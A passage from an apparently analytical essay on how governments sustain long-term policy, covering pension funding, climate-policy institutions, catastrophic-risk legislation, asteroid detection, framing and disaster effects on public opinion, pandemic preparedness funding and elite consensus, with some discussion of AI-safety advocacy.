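*Process Tracing and Ideational Theories* (Jacobs, 2011) uses government archives to trace how officials came to believe that an investment would pay off. When German officials designed the world's first public pension scheme in 1889, they thought of it as a kind of insurance, so they planned for it to hold reserves as insurers do. The records contain no sign that anyone asked whether a future government might spend the fund, which political misappropriation wiped out within thirty years.

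In the 1920s, British ministers proposed a fully funded pension scheme and sent it to a committee of civil servants, who rejected it because they thought politicians could not resist spending the money. Britain adopted a pay-as-you-go scheme in 1925. Jacobs argues from the order of events that the officials' beliefs decided the matter. The ministers had proposed the option that cost voters more, despite facing elections, and it disappeared from the record after the unelected officials rejected it. Civil servants sometimes drop a plan because they expect ministers to hate it, but that is unlikely here because the ministers had proposed it themselves.

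The civil servants' pessimism has proved fairly accurate. Jacobs's *Introduction* (2011) to the part of *Governing for the Long Term* on later reforms describes how the earlier pension investments of three countries had failed by the 1970s and 1980s. Political attacks quickly ended the American investment, and the German one ended after three decades of economic distress and temptation. Canadian governments left contribution rates unchanged while costs rose. Germany had invested in 1889 partly because its officials overlooked a real danger. This is a little awkward for the theory's supporters, because it suggests that a country whose officials think harder about politics may invest less.

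Voters have similar doubts, and the design of a policy can ease them. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) report that a forty-year wait for the benefits of a Social Security reform reduced support only among respondents with little trust in government. The wait also mattered much less when the researchers described the reform as simple bookkeeping. In follow-up studies, people were more willing to pay higher taxes when the law would put the money in a trust fund for a named purpose. A credible design may therefore help with two of Jacobs's conditions, by reassuring officials and making voters less likely to rebel.

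### Why some rich democracies invest more in the climate

Each pension case was shaped partly by particular people and chance events. Finnegan (2019), in *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, compared 18 rich democracies between 1995 and 2009 to test whether lasting features of a political system create the same conditions.

The comparison needs a common measure of how much each country was investing. Finnegan used estimates of the gap between what energy users effectively paid for carbon-based energy and its undistorted world price:

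$$Z_E = p_E + \lambda_E$$

Here $p_E$ is the world price of a type of energy, $Z_E$ is its effective price to the user, and $\lambda_E$ is the amount that government policy adds or subtracts. Averaged over 33 sectors, $\lambda_E$ ranged from $655 per tonne of oil equivalent in Denmark down to $13 in France, and was negative in Australia, Canada and the United States, where policy on balance subsidised fossil energy.

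Finnegan's first explanation is proportional representation, under which a party's share of seats closely follows its share of votes. This gives politicians more electoral safety, because a governing party that loses a few points of support loses a few seats, while under plurality rules, as in Britain, it can lose its majority. Proportional systems also tend to produce coalitions, which add to that safety by making it harder for voters to decide whom to blame for a higher fuel bill.

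His second explanation is *concertation*, the routine involvement of national employers' associations and trade unions in drafting policy before it reaches parliament. A government can use these talks to compensate the industries that would lose from a climate law, for instance with exemptions or refunds. Both sides expect to meet again on other subjects, so each has a reason to keep its word. An industry that takes part in the talks also has less need to campaign publicly against the policy.

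Finnegan scored concertation from 0 to 2 and controlled for European Union membership, veto points, the governing parties' environmental leanings, fossil fuel production and economic growth. The table shows the change in the price gap associated with a one-point increase in concertation. Its figures are based on the assumption that the regressions used thousands of dollars, as the country averages imply.

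| Price gap, per tonne of oil equivalent | Comparing countries | Same country over time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | +$141 | +$46 |
| Consumers | +$264 | +$74 |
| Producers | +$25 (not significant) | +$20 (not significant) |
| Consumers' gap minus producers' | +$238 | +$54 |

Countries with strong concertation raised more from the climate-relevant part of energy prices, and nearly all of the extra came from households. Proportional representation was associated with the same pattern. In the most extreme case, Danish consumers paid on average $1,000 more per tonne than Danish producers.

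The two institutions should reinforce each other. A government that can charge households without much electoral risk can exempt heavy industry and still have a meaningful policy. Once compensated, industry has less reason to tell households what the policy costs them, which lowers the electoral risk further. The Scandinavian carbon taxes of the early 1990s followed this pattern, with large exemptions for energy-intensive firms and little public conflict. Under plurality rules, a government that is afraid to charge voters has to put the cost on industry, which then fights the law in public and gets its allies to repeal it when they return to power.

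Finnegan's estimates allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. Let $d$ be an index of how far seats depart from votes, with zero meaning perfect proportionality. The estimated gain from an extra point of concertation, in dollars per tonne, is then

$$84.7 - 7.66\,d$$

The gain is about $85 in a perfectly proportional system and falls to about $8 when $d$ is 10. But the interaction is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it depends on changes in concertation in just nine of the 18 countries. Mutual reinforcement is plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for concertation alone.

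A bigger doubt concerns the measure itself, which counts every policy that changes the price of fossil energy. A petrol tax raised to reduce a budget deficit therefore counts as an investment in the climate. That would exaggerate the foresight of high-tax countries, several of which also have proportional elections and strong concertation. But the measure also omits voluntary agreements with industry, which were common in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, and this would understate those countries' foresight.

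Matto Mildenberger, another political scientist who studies climate policy, is more critical of concertation. He argues that it gives polluters a permanent role in policymaking and entrenches weak policy. Finnegan replies that Mildenberger judges climate policy only by its cost to producers and ignores what consumers pay. Finnegan also expects the burden on industry to rise gradually through later negotiations. But concertation had no clear effect on producers' costs in the years he studied, so Mildenberger's criticism stands for that period. Exempting an industry may still be worthwhile if it helps a tax survive.

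Finnegan's results are compatible with Jacobs's finding that groups invest when nobody can strike a private bargain with the government, because the two cases differ in what groups can shift. A pension cut moves a future loss from employers to retired people. No law can shift a stable climate from one group to another, because everyone will share it, so groups can bargain only over who pays today. Countries can also act without the Scandinavian arrangement. Britain, with plurality elections and weak concertation, passed its Climate Change Act in 2008 with support from all the main parties.

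### Putting a small measure into a large bill

Both theories assume that an organised group has a stake in the problem, and Jacobs accepts that the logic of the pension cases does not apply without one. No such group represents the potential victims of a supervolcano, for example. In the United States, people who worry about such risks have instead attached modest provisions to bills that Congress was going to pass anyway.

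The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces, is the favourite bill for attaching measures on catastrophic risk because Congress has passed one every year since 1961. A separate bill on the subject would struggle to get time for debate. As a few pages in the defence act, the same measure needs sponsors with influence on the relevant committee and no powerful opponent. Few legislators will vote against a bill that covers soldiers' pay in order to block a risk assessment, and voters will not punish them for a clause they have never heard of.

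The same process removes anything expensive or controversial. Negotiators want the bill to pass on time, and the easiest way to handle a provision that upsets an industry or a committee chair is to drop it. The measures that survive tend to require studies, plans and reports.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act is a good example of legislation that voters had not asked for and few can have noticed. Gary Peters, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, and Rob Portman, its senior Republican, introduced it in June 2022 as a separate bill that would have set up an interagency committee on catastrophic risk. Congress put a revised version into the defence act for fiscal year 2023, which passed the House by 350 votes to 80 and the Senate by 83 to 11. President Biden signed it in December 2022.

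The enacted version required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the disaster agency FEMA to report to Congress within a year, and every ten years after that, on risks that could set back human civilisation across the globe. The act names severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies. It also calls for a strategy to meet civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, and an exercise to test that strategy.

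The research institute RAND carried out the assessment for the department and published it in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline for the report to Congress. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues, covered artificial intelligence as its emerging technology. It concluded that catastrophic risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade, mostly because of human activity. It recommended more research to reduce the uncertainty, and planning before that research is finished.

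The act achieved a respectable amount for a few pages of legislation, and it gives officials a mandate to work on subjects that are otherwise easy to dismiss as science fiction. But it set aside no money for reducing any of the risks it lists. Portman left the Senate eleven days after the signing, and Peters did not run again in 2026 and leaves in January 2027. The next assessment is not due until the 2030s, so someone else will have to ask for it.

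### Twenty years of looking for asteroids

The search for dangerous asteroids shows that quiet pressure from Congress can produce results. In 1998, under pressure from the House science committee, NASA adopted a ten-year goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across, any of which could cause a global disaster if it hit. The search was cheap, and astronomers could do it with fairly modest telescopes on the ground. NASA announced in 2011 that it had passed 90 per cent, a few years late.

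Congress then set NASA a much harder target. Representative Dana Rohrabacher sponsored a bill to extend the search to near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, which could devastate a region. The bill, named after George Brown, a former chair of the House science committee, became law as a section of the NASA Authorization Act of 2005. It required NASA to find 90 per cent of these objects by the end of 2020. They are much fainter than the larger objects and far more numerous, at roughly 25,000 by current estimates.

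In American budgeting, an authorisation act tells an agency what to do, and a separate appropriations act provides the money. Congress set the goal for finding near-Earth objects in an authorisation act, but NASA told Congress in 2007 that it could not afford to start a new survey programme. In 2010, the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* reported that the administration had not requested new funds for the goal and Congress had not appropriated any. The search's budget grew from about $4 million a year at that time to $40 million by 2014, but NASA's inspector general estimated that year that astronomers had found only about 10 per cent of the objects.

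Well under half of them had been found by the deadline, and still only about 45 per cent by 2025, but nobody lost an election over the delay.

The shortfall was largely due to inadequate equipment. Many asteroids are as dark as coal and reflect little sunlight, but they are warm enough to glow in the infrared, which the atmosphere mostly blocks. The obvious solution is an infrared telescope in space. Scientists began proposing one in the mid-2000s, and for more than a decade it had to compete for funds with missions to other planets. NASA judged those competitions mainly on scientific merit, which is a poor criterion for choosing a warning system. In 2019 NASA agreed to build the telescope, now called NEO Surveyor, as a planetary defence project. In 2022 it cut the project's planned budget to help pay for other missions and delayed the launch by about two years. The approved cost is $1.2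 billion.

When NASA chose a rocket for the telescope in February 2025, it expected to launch no earlier than September 2027. In its first five years of observation, the telescope should find about two-thirds of the undiscovered objects larger than 140 metres. If it works as planned, NASA will probably reach the goal set in 2005 in the late 2030s, nearly two decades late.

Governments adopted these measures without public demand, the one in the defence act in only six months, but paying for them was harder. A provision that costs nobody anything attracts no opponents, but it also gives nobody a reason to defend its budget each year against programmes backed by contractors, patients or pensioners. NASA had to ask for its asteroid money every year, whereas the pension reforms wrote a payroll tax into the law, so the money kept coming unless a later government acted to stop it.

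## Tying a distant risk to present priorities and events

Legislators can order a study through a clause that nobody notices, but they can seldom raise much money or restrain a powerful industry that way. Advocates of a larger policy usually need some public attention. A distant risk attracts little by itself, so they may try to link it to present concerns or events. One way is *framing*, which means presenting a risk or a policy in terms of something people already care about, such as jobs or energy bills. Advocates can also wait for an event that makes the danger vivid and act before interest fades.

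Framing can mean describing a policy differently or changing the policy itself. A minister who wants a carbon tax can describe it as a boost to clean industry, or can change the law and the budget to spend the revenue on insulation, so that voters have warmer homes next winter. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on climate policy.

### New words for the same policy

Telling people that a climate policy will bring other benefits has done little to raise support for it in experiments. *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments with 1,664 Americans. Participants read a text that justified climate policy by reduced climate risks, economic benefits, stronger communities or better health. The choice of justification made no consistent difference to their support for government action or their willingness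 to act themselves. An earlier study had suggested that such benefits could win over people who doubted climate change, and Bernauer and McGrath reused some of its wording. Among doubters, some of the larger estimated effects were negative, though this could have been chance.

Their explanation for these null results is that Americans had already heard years of competing arguments about the climate, and that ideology, income and social circle shape opinions more than a short text can. People who know little about a subject, or have mixed feelings about it, may be easier to sway. Public opinion on AI is newer and probably less settled, so the results may not fully apply to AI.

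A much larger experiment also found that emphasising side benefits did not help, but that other messages could work. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 31,324 Americans, most of whom did one of 17 short exercises. A control group watched a video about tying knots. Everyone could then sign a petition, donate money or write to a representative, among other things. One exercise described the jobs, cleaner air and energy independence that climate action could bring, and asked people to write about benefits they had experienced. This exercise did no better than the control video on any measure.

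The most consistently effective exercise described successful climate campaigns and the happiness people can get from taking part. It raised an index of political activity by 6 percentage points and an index of awareness-raising by 10. An appeal to keep America's natural places pure and sacred increased financial support, even among Republicans. A patriotic appeal raised the share who wrote to a representative from 41 to about 47 per cent. People seem to respond better to appeals to their own values, or to the idea that they can make a difference, than to a list of extra benefits. Two weeks later the researchers detected no effect from any exercise, but only a quarter of the participants came back, too few to rule out a lasting effect.

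In September 2026, British MPs on the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee nevertheless recommended dropping "net zero" from the name of the government department responsible for it and talking more about energy security, bills and health (*Zero sum game*, 2026). The committee cites polling in which 60 per cent supported the net zero target and about a quarter opposed it. Three-quarters of the opponents expected it to leave them worse off. If that is why they oppose it, renaming the department will not help much. The committee partly accepts this, since it also wants the people being asked to change to experience the benefits more directly.

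### Putting a present benefit into the policy

Adding a real benefit has a better record, but the evidence conflicts. For *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) asked 2,476 Americans to choose between pairs of climate policy packages whose contents varied randomly.

| Change to the package | Effect on how often people chose it (percentage points) |
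|---|---|
| Add a job guarantee | +12 |
| Add affordable housing | +11 |
| Add unionised clean-energy jobs | +10 |
| Add a $15 minimum wage | +9 |
| Add free college tuition | +8 |
| Add government-run health insurance | +7 |
| Add retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 |
| Raise household energy costs by $35 a month instead of $10 | −12 |
| Raise household energy costs by $55 a month instead of $10 | −21 |

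Free tuition and health insurance pleased Democrats but put off Republicans. Housing and the minimum wage made little difference to Republicans either way.

*Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (Marshall, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) found that combining climate measures with other policies did not raise support for them. The study asked 2,521 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, how strongly they supported four climate measures. Some people saw the measures alone, while others saw each one combined with a second policy. Adding social justice measures reduced support among conservatives without raising it among liberals. Adding a pause on new environmental regulations reduced support among liberals without raising it among conservatives. Adding infrastructure or economic redistribution made no significant difference.

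The two studies used different questions, which probably explains much of the conflict between their results. Bergquist's respondents had to pick one of two packages, so someone who disliked both could still prefer the one with affordable housing. Their choice shows that housing is popular, but not that it makes climate policy acceptable to people who would otherwise reject it. Marshall's respondents could oppose everything. Marshall's question is closer to the choice a legislature usually faces, which is whether to pass a package or do nothing.

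*Effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy*, a study of 9,115 Americans and Germans, found that combining measures people want with ones they don't can increase support. But it also made people expect more restrictions on how they live, and complicated packages could draw attention to the expensive parts. In Bergquist's experiment, the higher energy bill reduced support more than the most popular addition raised it. Keeping today's costs low may therefore build more support for a long-term policy than adding something popular to it.

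### A test of messages about AI

Campaigners on AI risk face the same choice between describing the distant danger and talking about something closer. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of human extinction have failed to create a mass movement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect an unprecedented danger with their own lives. They acknowledge that they infer this explanation from research on other subjects. Their more direct evidence comes from a test of messages.

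In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so nobody could rate every message highly.

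Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so their appeal seems to depend less on the exact wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It ranked highest among people aged 18 to 24, at fourth out of six. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health, which suggests that three messages are too few to represent a theme reliably.

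The method measures only the relative appeal of the six themes, so a theme's rank doesn't show whether it would move people to act. Nobody signed a petition in the test, and there was no comparison group that saw no message. Respondents were predicting what would move them, which people are not always good at. The side-benefits exercise in the climate experiment had no effect, even though a panel of experts had found it promising enough to select.

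Focus group participants cared a great deal about losing work to AI, but they rarely connected it with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So while the test is fair evidence of which subjects catch people's attention, it cannot show that a message would change a vote, let alone a law. Campaigners also disagree about whether AI should become a bigger election issue.

### Laws written for the nearer harm

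The main drawback of framing a distant risk around a present concern is that, if the framing succeeds, a government might address only the present concern. If voters worry about jobs, it might respond with retraining schemes and more generous unemployment benefits. These may be good policies, but they do not make a dangerous AI model any safer. So the theme that did best in the message test may be among the least useful for preventing a catastrophe.

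Harm to children is a more promising starting point, because it comes from how a model behaves. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. These measures could also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a lasting agenda. But they acknowledge that lawmakers might stop at age limits, parental controls or content warnings, which would calm the public without giving regulators new ways to address larger dangers.

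Whether such a law reduces the long-term risk depends largely on how it is drafted. A law prompted by teenagers' deaths would naturally cover chatbots offered to the public and require companies to test how they handle conversations about self-harm. A company could pass every test and still release a model that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen. If the duty to test began only when a product went on sale, the law would also not cover a model that the company used internally. Legislators could write broader duties, but the event that put the bill on their agenda gives them little reason to, and each extension gives the industry another reason to oppose the bill. Tying climate policy to energy security has a similar weakness, because energy security is a good argument for wind farms but also, in a country with offshore gas, an argument for drilling.

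Jess Whittlestone, an adviser to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* in response to a sharp fall in political interest in AI safety. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023. When the same series of meetings reached Paris in early 2025, it was called the "AI Action Summit", and the US vice president, JD Vance, announced there that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

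Whittlestone recommends three paths, ideally followed at the same time by different organisations:

- Make better arguments for AI safety, either to decision-makers or to a wider public that could put pressure on them.
- Treat the present level of interest as fixed, and design proposals that reduce AI risks while also serving another political goal.
- Accept that interest rises and falls, and have policies ready for when it returns.

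On the second path, the shared benefit must be genuine. Whittlestone considers it dishonest to present a safety measure as something else. It would also be imprudent, because a government that never receives the promised benefit has no reason to keep the policy.

Three kinds of proposal could serve present priorities while also reducing long-term risks. Using AI to develop vaccines would appeal to governments that want innovation, and could protect people against pathogens engineered with AI. Government experts who test new models can identify commercial opportunities and foreign threats as well as safety problems. Plans for responding to a major AI-enabled cyberattack could be useful within a year, and could also make it easier to spot early signs of something worse.

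Each proposal begins with a measure that reduces some AI risk, so it is less likely to miss that risk than a law written in response to a more immediate harm. It may still cover only part of the danger. Vaccines, for example, would not help against an AI system that escaped human control. The present priority a measure is tied to can also displace other work. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias. Testing of advanced models for serious dangers continued because it fitted the new name.

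### Why proposals have to be ready

The advice to prepare for renewed interest has a long history in political science. John Kingdon developed the best-known version in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon describes three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, officials come to see some conditions as problems that need action, perhaps because of a new statistic or an accident. In the policy stream, specialists spend years proposing, criticising and revising solutions, most of which are never adopted. The politics stream consists of elections, changes in the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

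A *policy window* is a short period when the streams meet and a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. Some are predictable, such as when a law comes up for renewal in Congress. Others follow a *focusing event*, a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of officials and the public at the same time. Someone usually has to connect the streams, and Kingdon calls such people *policy entrepreneurs*. They may have promoted their solution for years, sometimes as an answer to a different problem.

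Policy windows close when attention moves on, when key people leave, or when officials feel they have done enough. Few good laws can be written from scratch while one is open, because specialists have to show that a proposal is technically workable, affordable and acceptable to legislators, which often takes years. A proposal that has been through this process has an advantage over a better idea that arrives late. Anyone who prepares early can gain this advantage, including an industry that has drafted a weaker bill.

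Kingdon's account of policy windows is more useful for preparing than for predicting, because it is much easier to identify a window after a law has passed than to say in advance whether an event will open one. Advocates also can't choose which subject an event draws attention to. A cyberattack carried out with AI would help people who have a cybersecurity bill ready, but might do little for a proposal about loss of control over AI.

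### How much disasters change opinion

In July 2021, about ten weeks before a federal election, floods killed more than 180 people in Germany. Their scale and timing made them a strong test of whether a disaster can move votes towards climate policy. The political scientists Hanno Hilbig and Sascha Riaz measured the effect using a survey of over 600,000 Germans and local election results. Their summary, JOP Blog's *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, reports that living in a flooded area had a negligible effect on concern about the climate or support for the Green Party. Even in the worst-hit region, the swing to the Greens was only about two percentage points larger than in unaffected parts of the same state. Support for the Greens rose nationwide just after the floods, probably because of the news coverage, but fell back within weeks. Incumbents who promised reconstruction money gained,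 in line with the American evidence on relief spending.

In *Flooding the vote*, Arin, Devereux and colleagues (2025) followed individual voters instead of places. They found that exposure to the floods made people who had not previously voted Green four to five points more likely to do so, but made previous Green voters less likely to. They argue that these opposite shifts help explain why earlier studies found little effect.

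Earlier Green supporters can explain only part of the gap between the estimates. The Greens won about 9 per cent of the vote at the 2017 election. If the other 91 per cent of voters became four points more likely to vote Green, the earlier supporters would have to become about 40 points less likely to do so for the average to stay the same. Moving house may account for some of the gap, because people who left the flood zones reacted more strongly than those who stayed, and studies that compare places wrongly count those who left as unaffected. Even the higher estimate shows only a modest response to a catastrophic flood.

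Swiss referendums show a clearer effect. Baccini and Leemann (2020), in *Do natural disasters help the environment?*, matched records of small local floods, landslides and debris flows with municipal results in nine climate-related votes. The pro-climate share of the vote was about 6 per cent higher after a local disaster, and up to 20 per cent higher in municipalities where people were more likely to connect such events with climate change. Turnout also rose. Floods did not affect votes on unrelated subjects such as the European Union, which makes it less likely that existing differences between municipalities explain the result. The effect had disappeared after ten months.

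The type of vote may explain why small floods in Switzerland apparently affected voting more than a catastrophe in Germany did. A Swiss voter whose basement had flooded could vote on a climate measure by itself, while a German voter had to choose a party that also had positions on many other issues. American ballot measures on disaster prevention have a similar advantage.

The Swiss case also shows why preparation matters. Baccini and Leemann point out that gathering signatures and getting a proposal through parliament takes too long for anyone to have launched one in response to a flood and still benefited from the extra support. Only proposals already on their way to a vote could gain.

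Disasters can also affect policy without changing public opinion much. Metz and Lieberherr, who study local parliaments in Switzerland, note that flood protection often changes after a disaster rather than before it. Baccini and Leemann cite research in which American politicians took more pro-climate positions after hurricanes. According to a 2024 working paper based on surveys from around the world, *Do climate-related disasters cause dissatisfaction with environmental policies?*, heatwaves, storms and floods make people less satisfied with environmental policy. But a 2025 research poster from the London School of Economics reports that extreme weather does not significantly change how much attention parties pay to the environment. Public dissatisfaction therefore helps only if someone turns it into a demand that parties can act on.

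### Pandemic money comes and goes

Outbreaks increase preparedness funding, at least for a while. The modern American system of public health preparedness grew out of the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. The following year, Congress provided about $940 million for state and local health departments to prepare for emergencies. By 2017 the annual figure had fallen to about $670 million. In 2026 it is $735 million, less than half the 2002 amount after adjusting for inflation, according to *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026).

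Congress has funded its response to each new outbreak with emergency money. It approved $5.4 billion in December 2014 to fight Ebola. When the Zika virus spread in 2016, the White House asked for $1.9 billion in February, and Congress agreed to $1.1 billion at the end of September. While waiting for that money, federal officials took about $44 million from state preparedness grants to spend on Zika, which left states with less to prepare for the next outbreak.

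Covid-19 created the best opportunity in living memory to win support for pandemic preparedness. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests and other defences against future pandemics. By then the economy had begun to replace the virus as voters' top concern, and Congress never approved spending on that scale. A law passed in December 2022 did create a White House office to coordinate pandemic policy, and the office opened in 2023.

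The second Trump administration left the office vacant, along with a biosecurity team at the National Security Council that had already been dissolved once and revived, according to The Straits Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?* In March 2025 the federal health department announced that it would take back about $11.4 billion in Covid-era grants that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had awarded. Most of this temporary funding supported laboratories and disease surveillance, which health departments also need between pandemics.

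In *Experts Sound the Alarm*, Abramsky (2026) gives the same $11.4 billion as an estimate of what states and local communities have lost since January 2025. The true loss may be smaller. McKillop and colleagues report that courts blocked the cuts in the states that sued, and the cases were still unresolved at the end of 2025.

Regular budgets have held up better than the emergency money. The president's budget for 2026 proposed cutting the CDC by about half, but Congress kept it at roughly $9.1 billion, almost unchanged from 2025. Congress also provided $1 billion for the national stockpile of medical supplies. But by May 2026 the CDC had about 3,600 fewer employees than in late 2024, a fall of roughly 28 per cent, according to *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (Trust for America's Health, 2026). The president's request for 2027 would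 shrink the federal role further. The White House denies that the country has become less prepared, and points to its help with an Ebola outbreak in central Africa this year.

Present priorities can also draw attention away from a distant risk. In February 2026, staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases were under instructions to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website, as HealthDay's *NIH Institute Told To Drop ‘Biodefense’ and 'Pandemic Preparedness' Language From Website* (2026) reports. The institute's leaders want to focus on the infectious diseases that Americans currently face. About a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget goes to research on emerging diseases and related threats, including viruses that have not yet infected anyone.

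## How agreement among parties and experts sustains policy, and how it breaks

A policy that voters do not notice lasts only while the people in office want to keep it. *Elite consensus* often protects such a policy. The term means agreement among party leaders, officials, experts and organised interests that a problem is real and a given response is acceptable.

### When rivals hold the same position

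Wlezien's model of voting helps to explain why such agreement can be stable. If two candidates take positions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ on an issue, the issue changes a voter's preference between them by

$$B\,b\left(|S-Q_1|^x-|S-Q_2|^x\right)$$

When both candidates hold the same position, the bracket is zero and the issue cannot decide the vote, however much weight $b$ the voter gives it. A party that breaks away creates a difference, but it gains almost nothing while $b$ is small and has to explain why it used to support the policy. The agreement becomes fragile when a party sees a way to make the issue matter to voters.

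Leaders can also move the voter's own position, $S$. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people mostly take their policy views from politicians and the media instead of working through the details themselves. The signals people take from these sources are called *elite cues*. They work best when an issue is complex or people know little about it, according to the research reviewed in *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025). Most long-term risks meet both conditions.

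The power of party cues is easy to exaggerate, however. Experiments with invented news stories usually find that people follow their party, but *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) used real coverage and found that most people barely changed their views. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* (Chong and Mullinix, 2019) found that cues matter less when people can easily tell whether a policy is liberal or conservative. Leaders therefore probably have most influence before people see an issue as either one.

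### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper uses the term *quiet politics* for policy-making on issues that voters ignore. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which an outsider buys a company against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules matter greatly to managers but bore nearly everyone else, and the managers usually got the rules they wanted. They had less control over the rules on executive pay, which makes voters angry. Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, concludes that business power falls as political salience rises.

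According to Culpepper, managers won mainly because they had better lobbyists and legislators deferred to their knowledge. Campaign donations mattered much less. This deference is a problem for anyone who hopes to govern AI through calm discussion among specialists, since many of them work for the AI companies. The asteroid search succeeded without public attention because no industry wanted asteroids to go undetected. When a policy would cost an industry money, the lack of public attention lets the industry weaken it unnoticed.

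### Nunn–Lugar: two decades of agreement

In 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart with about 30,000 nuclear warheads on its territory. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, proposed spending up to $1 billion of the defence budget on helping the Soviets through the crisis. But the United States was in a recession, and a Democrat had just won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania after campaigning on neglected problems at home. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the plan in November.

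Nunn then joined Richard Lugar, a senior Republican on foreign affairs, and narrowed the proposal to securing and destroying weapons. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who later became defence secretary, had just finished a study of what could happen to the Soviet arsenal, and he briefed a group of senators over breakfast. Within days the Senate voted 86 to 8 to add the new version to a bill implementing an arms control treaty. President George H. W. Bush signed the bill in December.

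The law let the Pentagon transfer up to $400 million from its other accounts, so the programme needed no new money. From 1994 Congress funded it directly through the annual defence budget. Funding fell from $400 million to $300 million for 1996, after Republicans took control of Congress, but recovered to about $440 million by 1999. It stayed within a few hundred million dollars of that level for the next decade.

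The agreement was never complete. Critics complained that American money freed Russia to spend its own on new weapons. Congress stopped the programme from paying to convert arms factories to civilian use, and required the president to certify every year that recipients met certain conditions. In 2002 the Bush administration could not certify Russia, and new projects stalled until Congress allowed a waiver. But these were disputes about how to run the programme, and neither party campaigned to abolish it.

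The Nunn-Lugar program was easier to defend than most preventive programs because it was cheap by the Pentagon's standards, American contractors did much of the work, and it had a respected sponsor in each party. It also produced countable results. Lugar's office published a running tally of dismantled weapons, which eventually included more than 7,600 deactivated strategic warheads. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons they had inherited.

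Congress kept funding the programme after Nunn retired in 1997 and Lugar lost a primary election in 2012. But in October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement on which the work there depended, and the agreement expired in June 2013. A narrower one replaced it, but most of the remaining nuclear security work in Russia ended after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Agreement in Washington had protected the programme through changes of American government for over twenty years, but could not keep Russia involved. The programme still operates in other countries.

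### How American climate policy lost its Republicans

Climate policy began with some of the same advantages. George H. W. Bush, running for president in 1988, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". In 1992 both parties accepted that climate change was a problem, and the Senate approved the UN climate convention with little dissent. But in July 1997 senators from both parties rejected the main remedy on offer, voting 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that spared developing countries from new emissions limits or seriously harmed the American economy.

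The Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto treaty that autumn anyway. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) surveyed Americans before and after the campaign. Overall opinion hardly moved, but the gap between the shares of strong Democrats and strong Republicans who believed the world was warming grew from about 5 percentage points to 18. The parties' voting records on the environment in Congress had been moving apart for years. McCright, Xiao and Dunlap (2014) found that the partisan divide among the public over environmental spending widened mostly after 1992.

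So leaders seem to have moved before the public did. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) reached a similar conclusion for 2002 to 2010 by combining 74 surveys. Public concern rose and fell largely with what politicians in Congress said and did, and with the economy, while extreme weather had no detectable effect.

But some Republican voters were apparently reacting against Democrats rather than simply copying Republican leaders. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Merkley and Stecula found that news coverage featured Democratic politicians calling for climate action more prominently than Republicans opposing it, and that these Democratic messages increased before Republican voters' doubts did. Advocates therefore face the risk that a famous politician who takes up their cause can push away voters in the other party.

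The last serious attempt at agreement came from business. In 2007 a group of large companies and environmental organisations, including BP, General Electric and the utility Duke Energy, called for a cap on emissions with tradable permits. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, supported a similar policy. The House passed such a bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour. The Senate gave up on its own version a year later.

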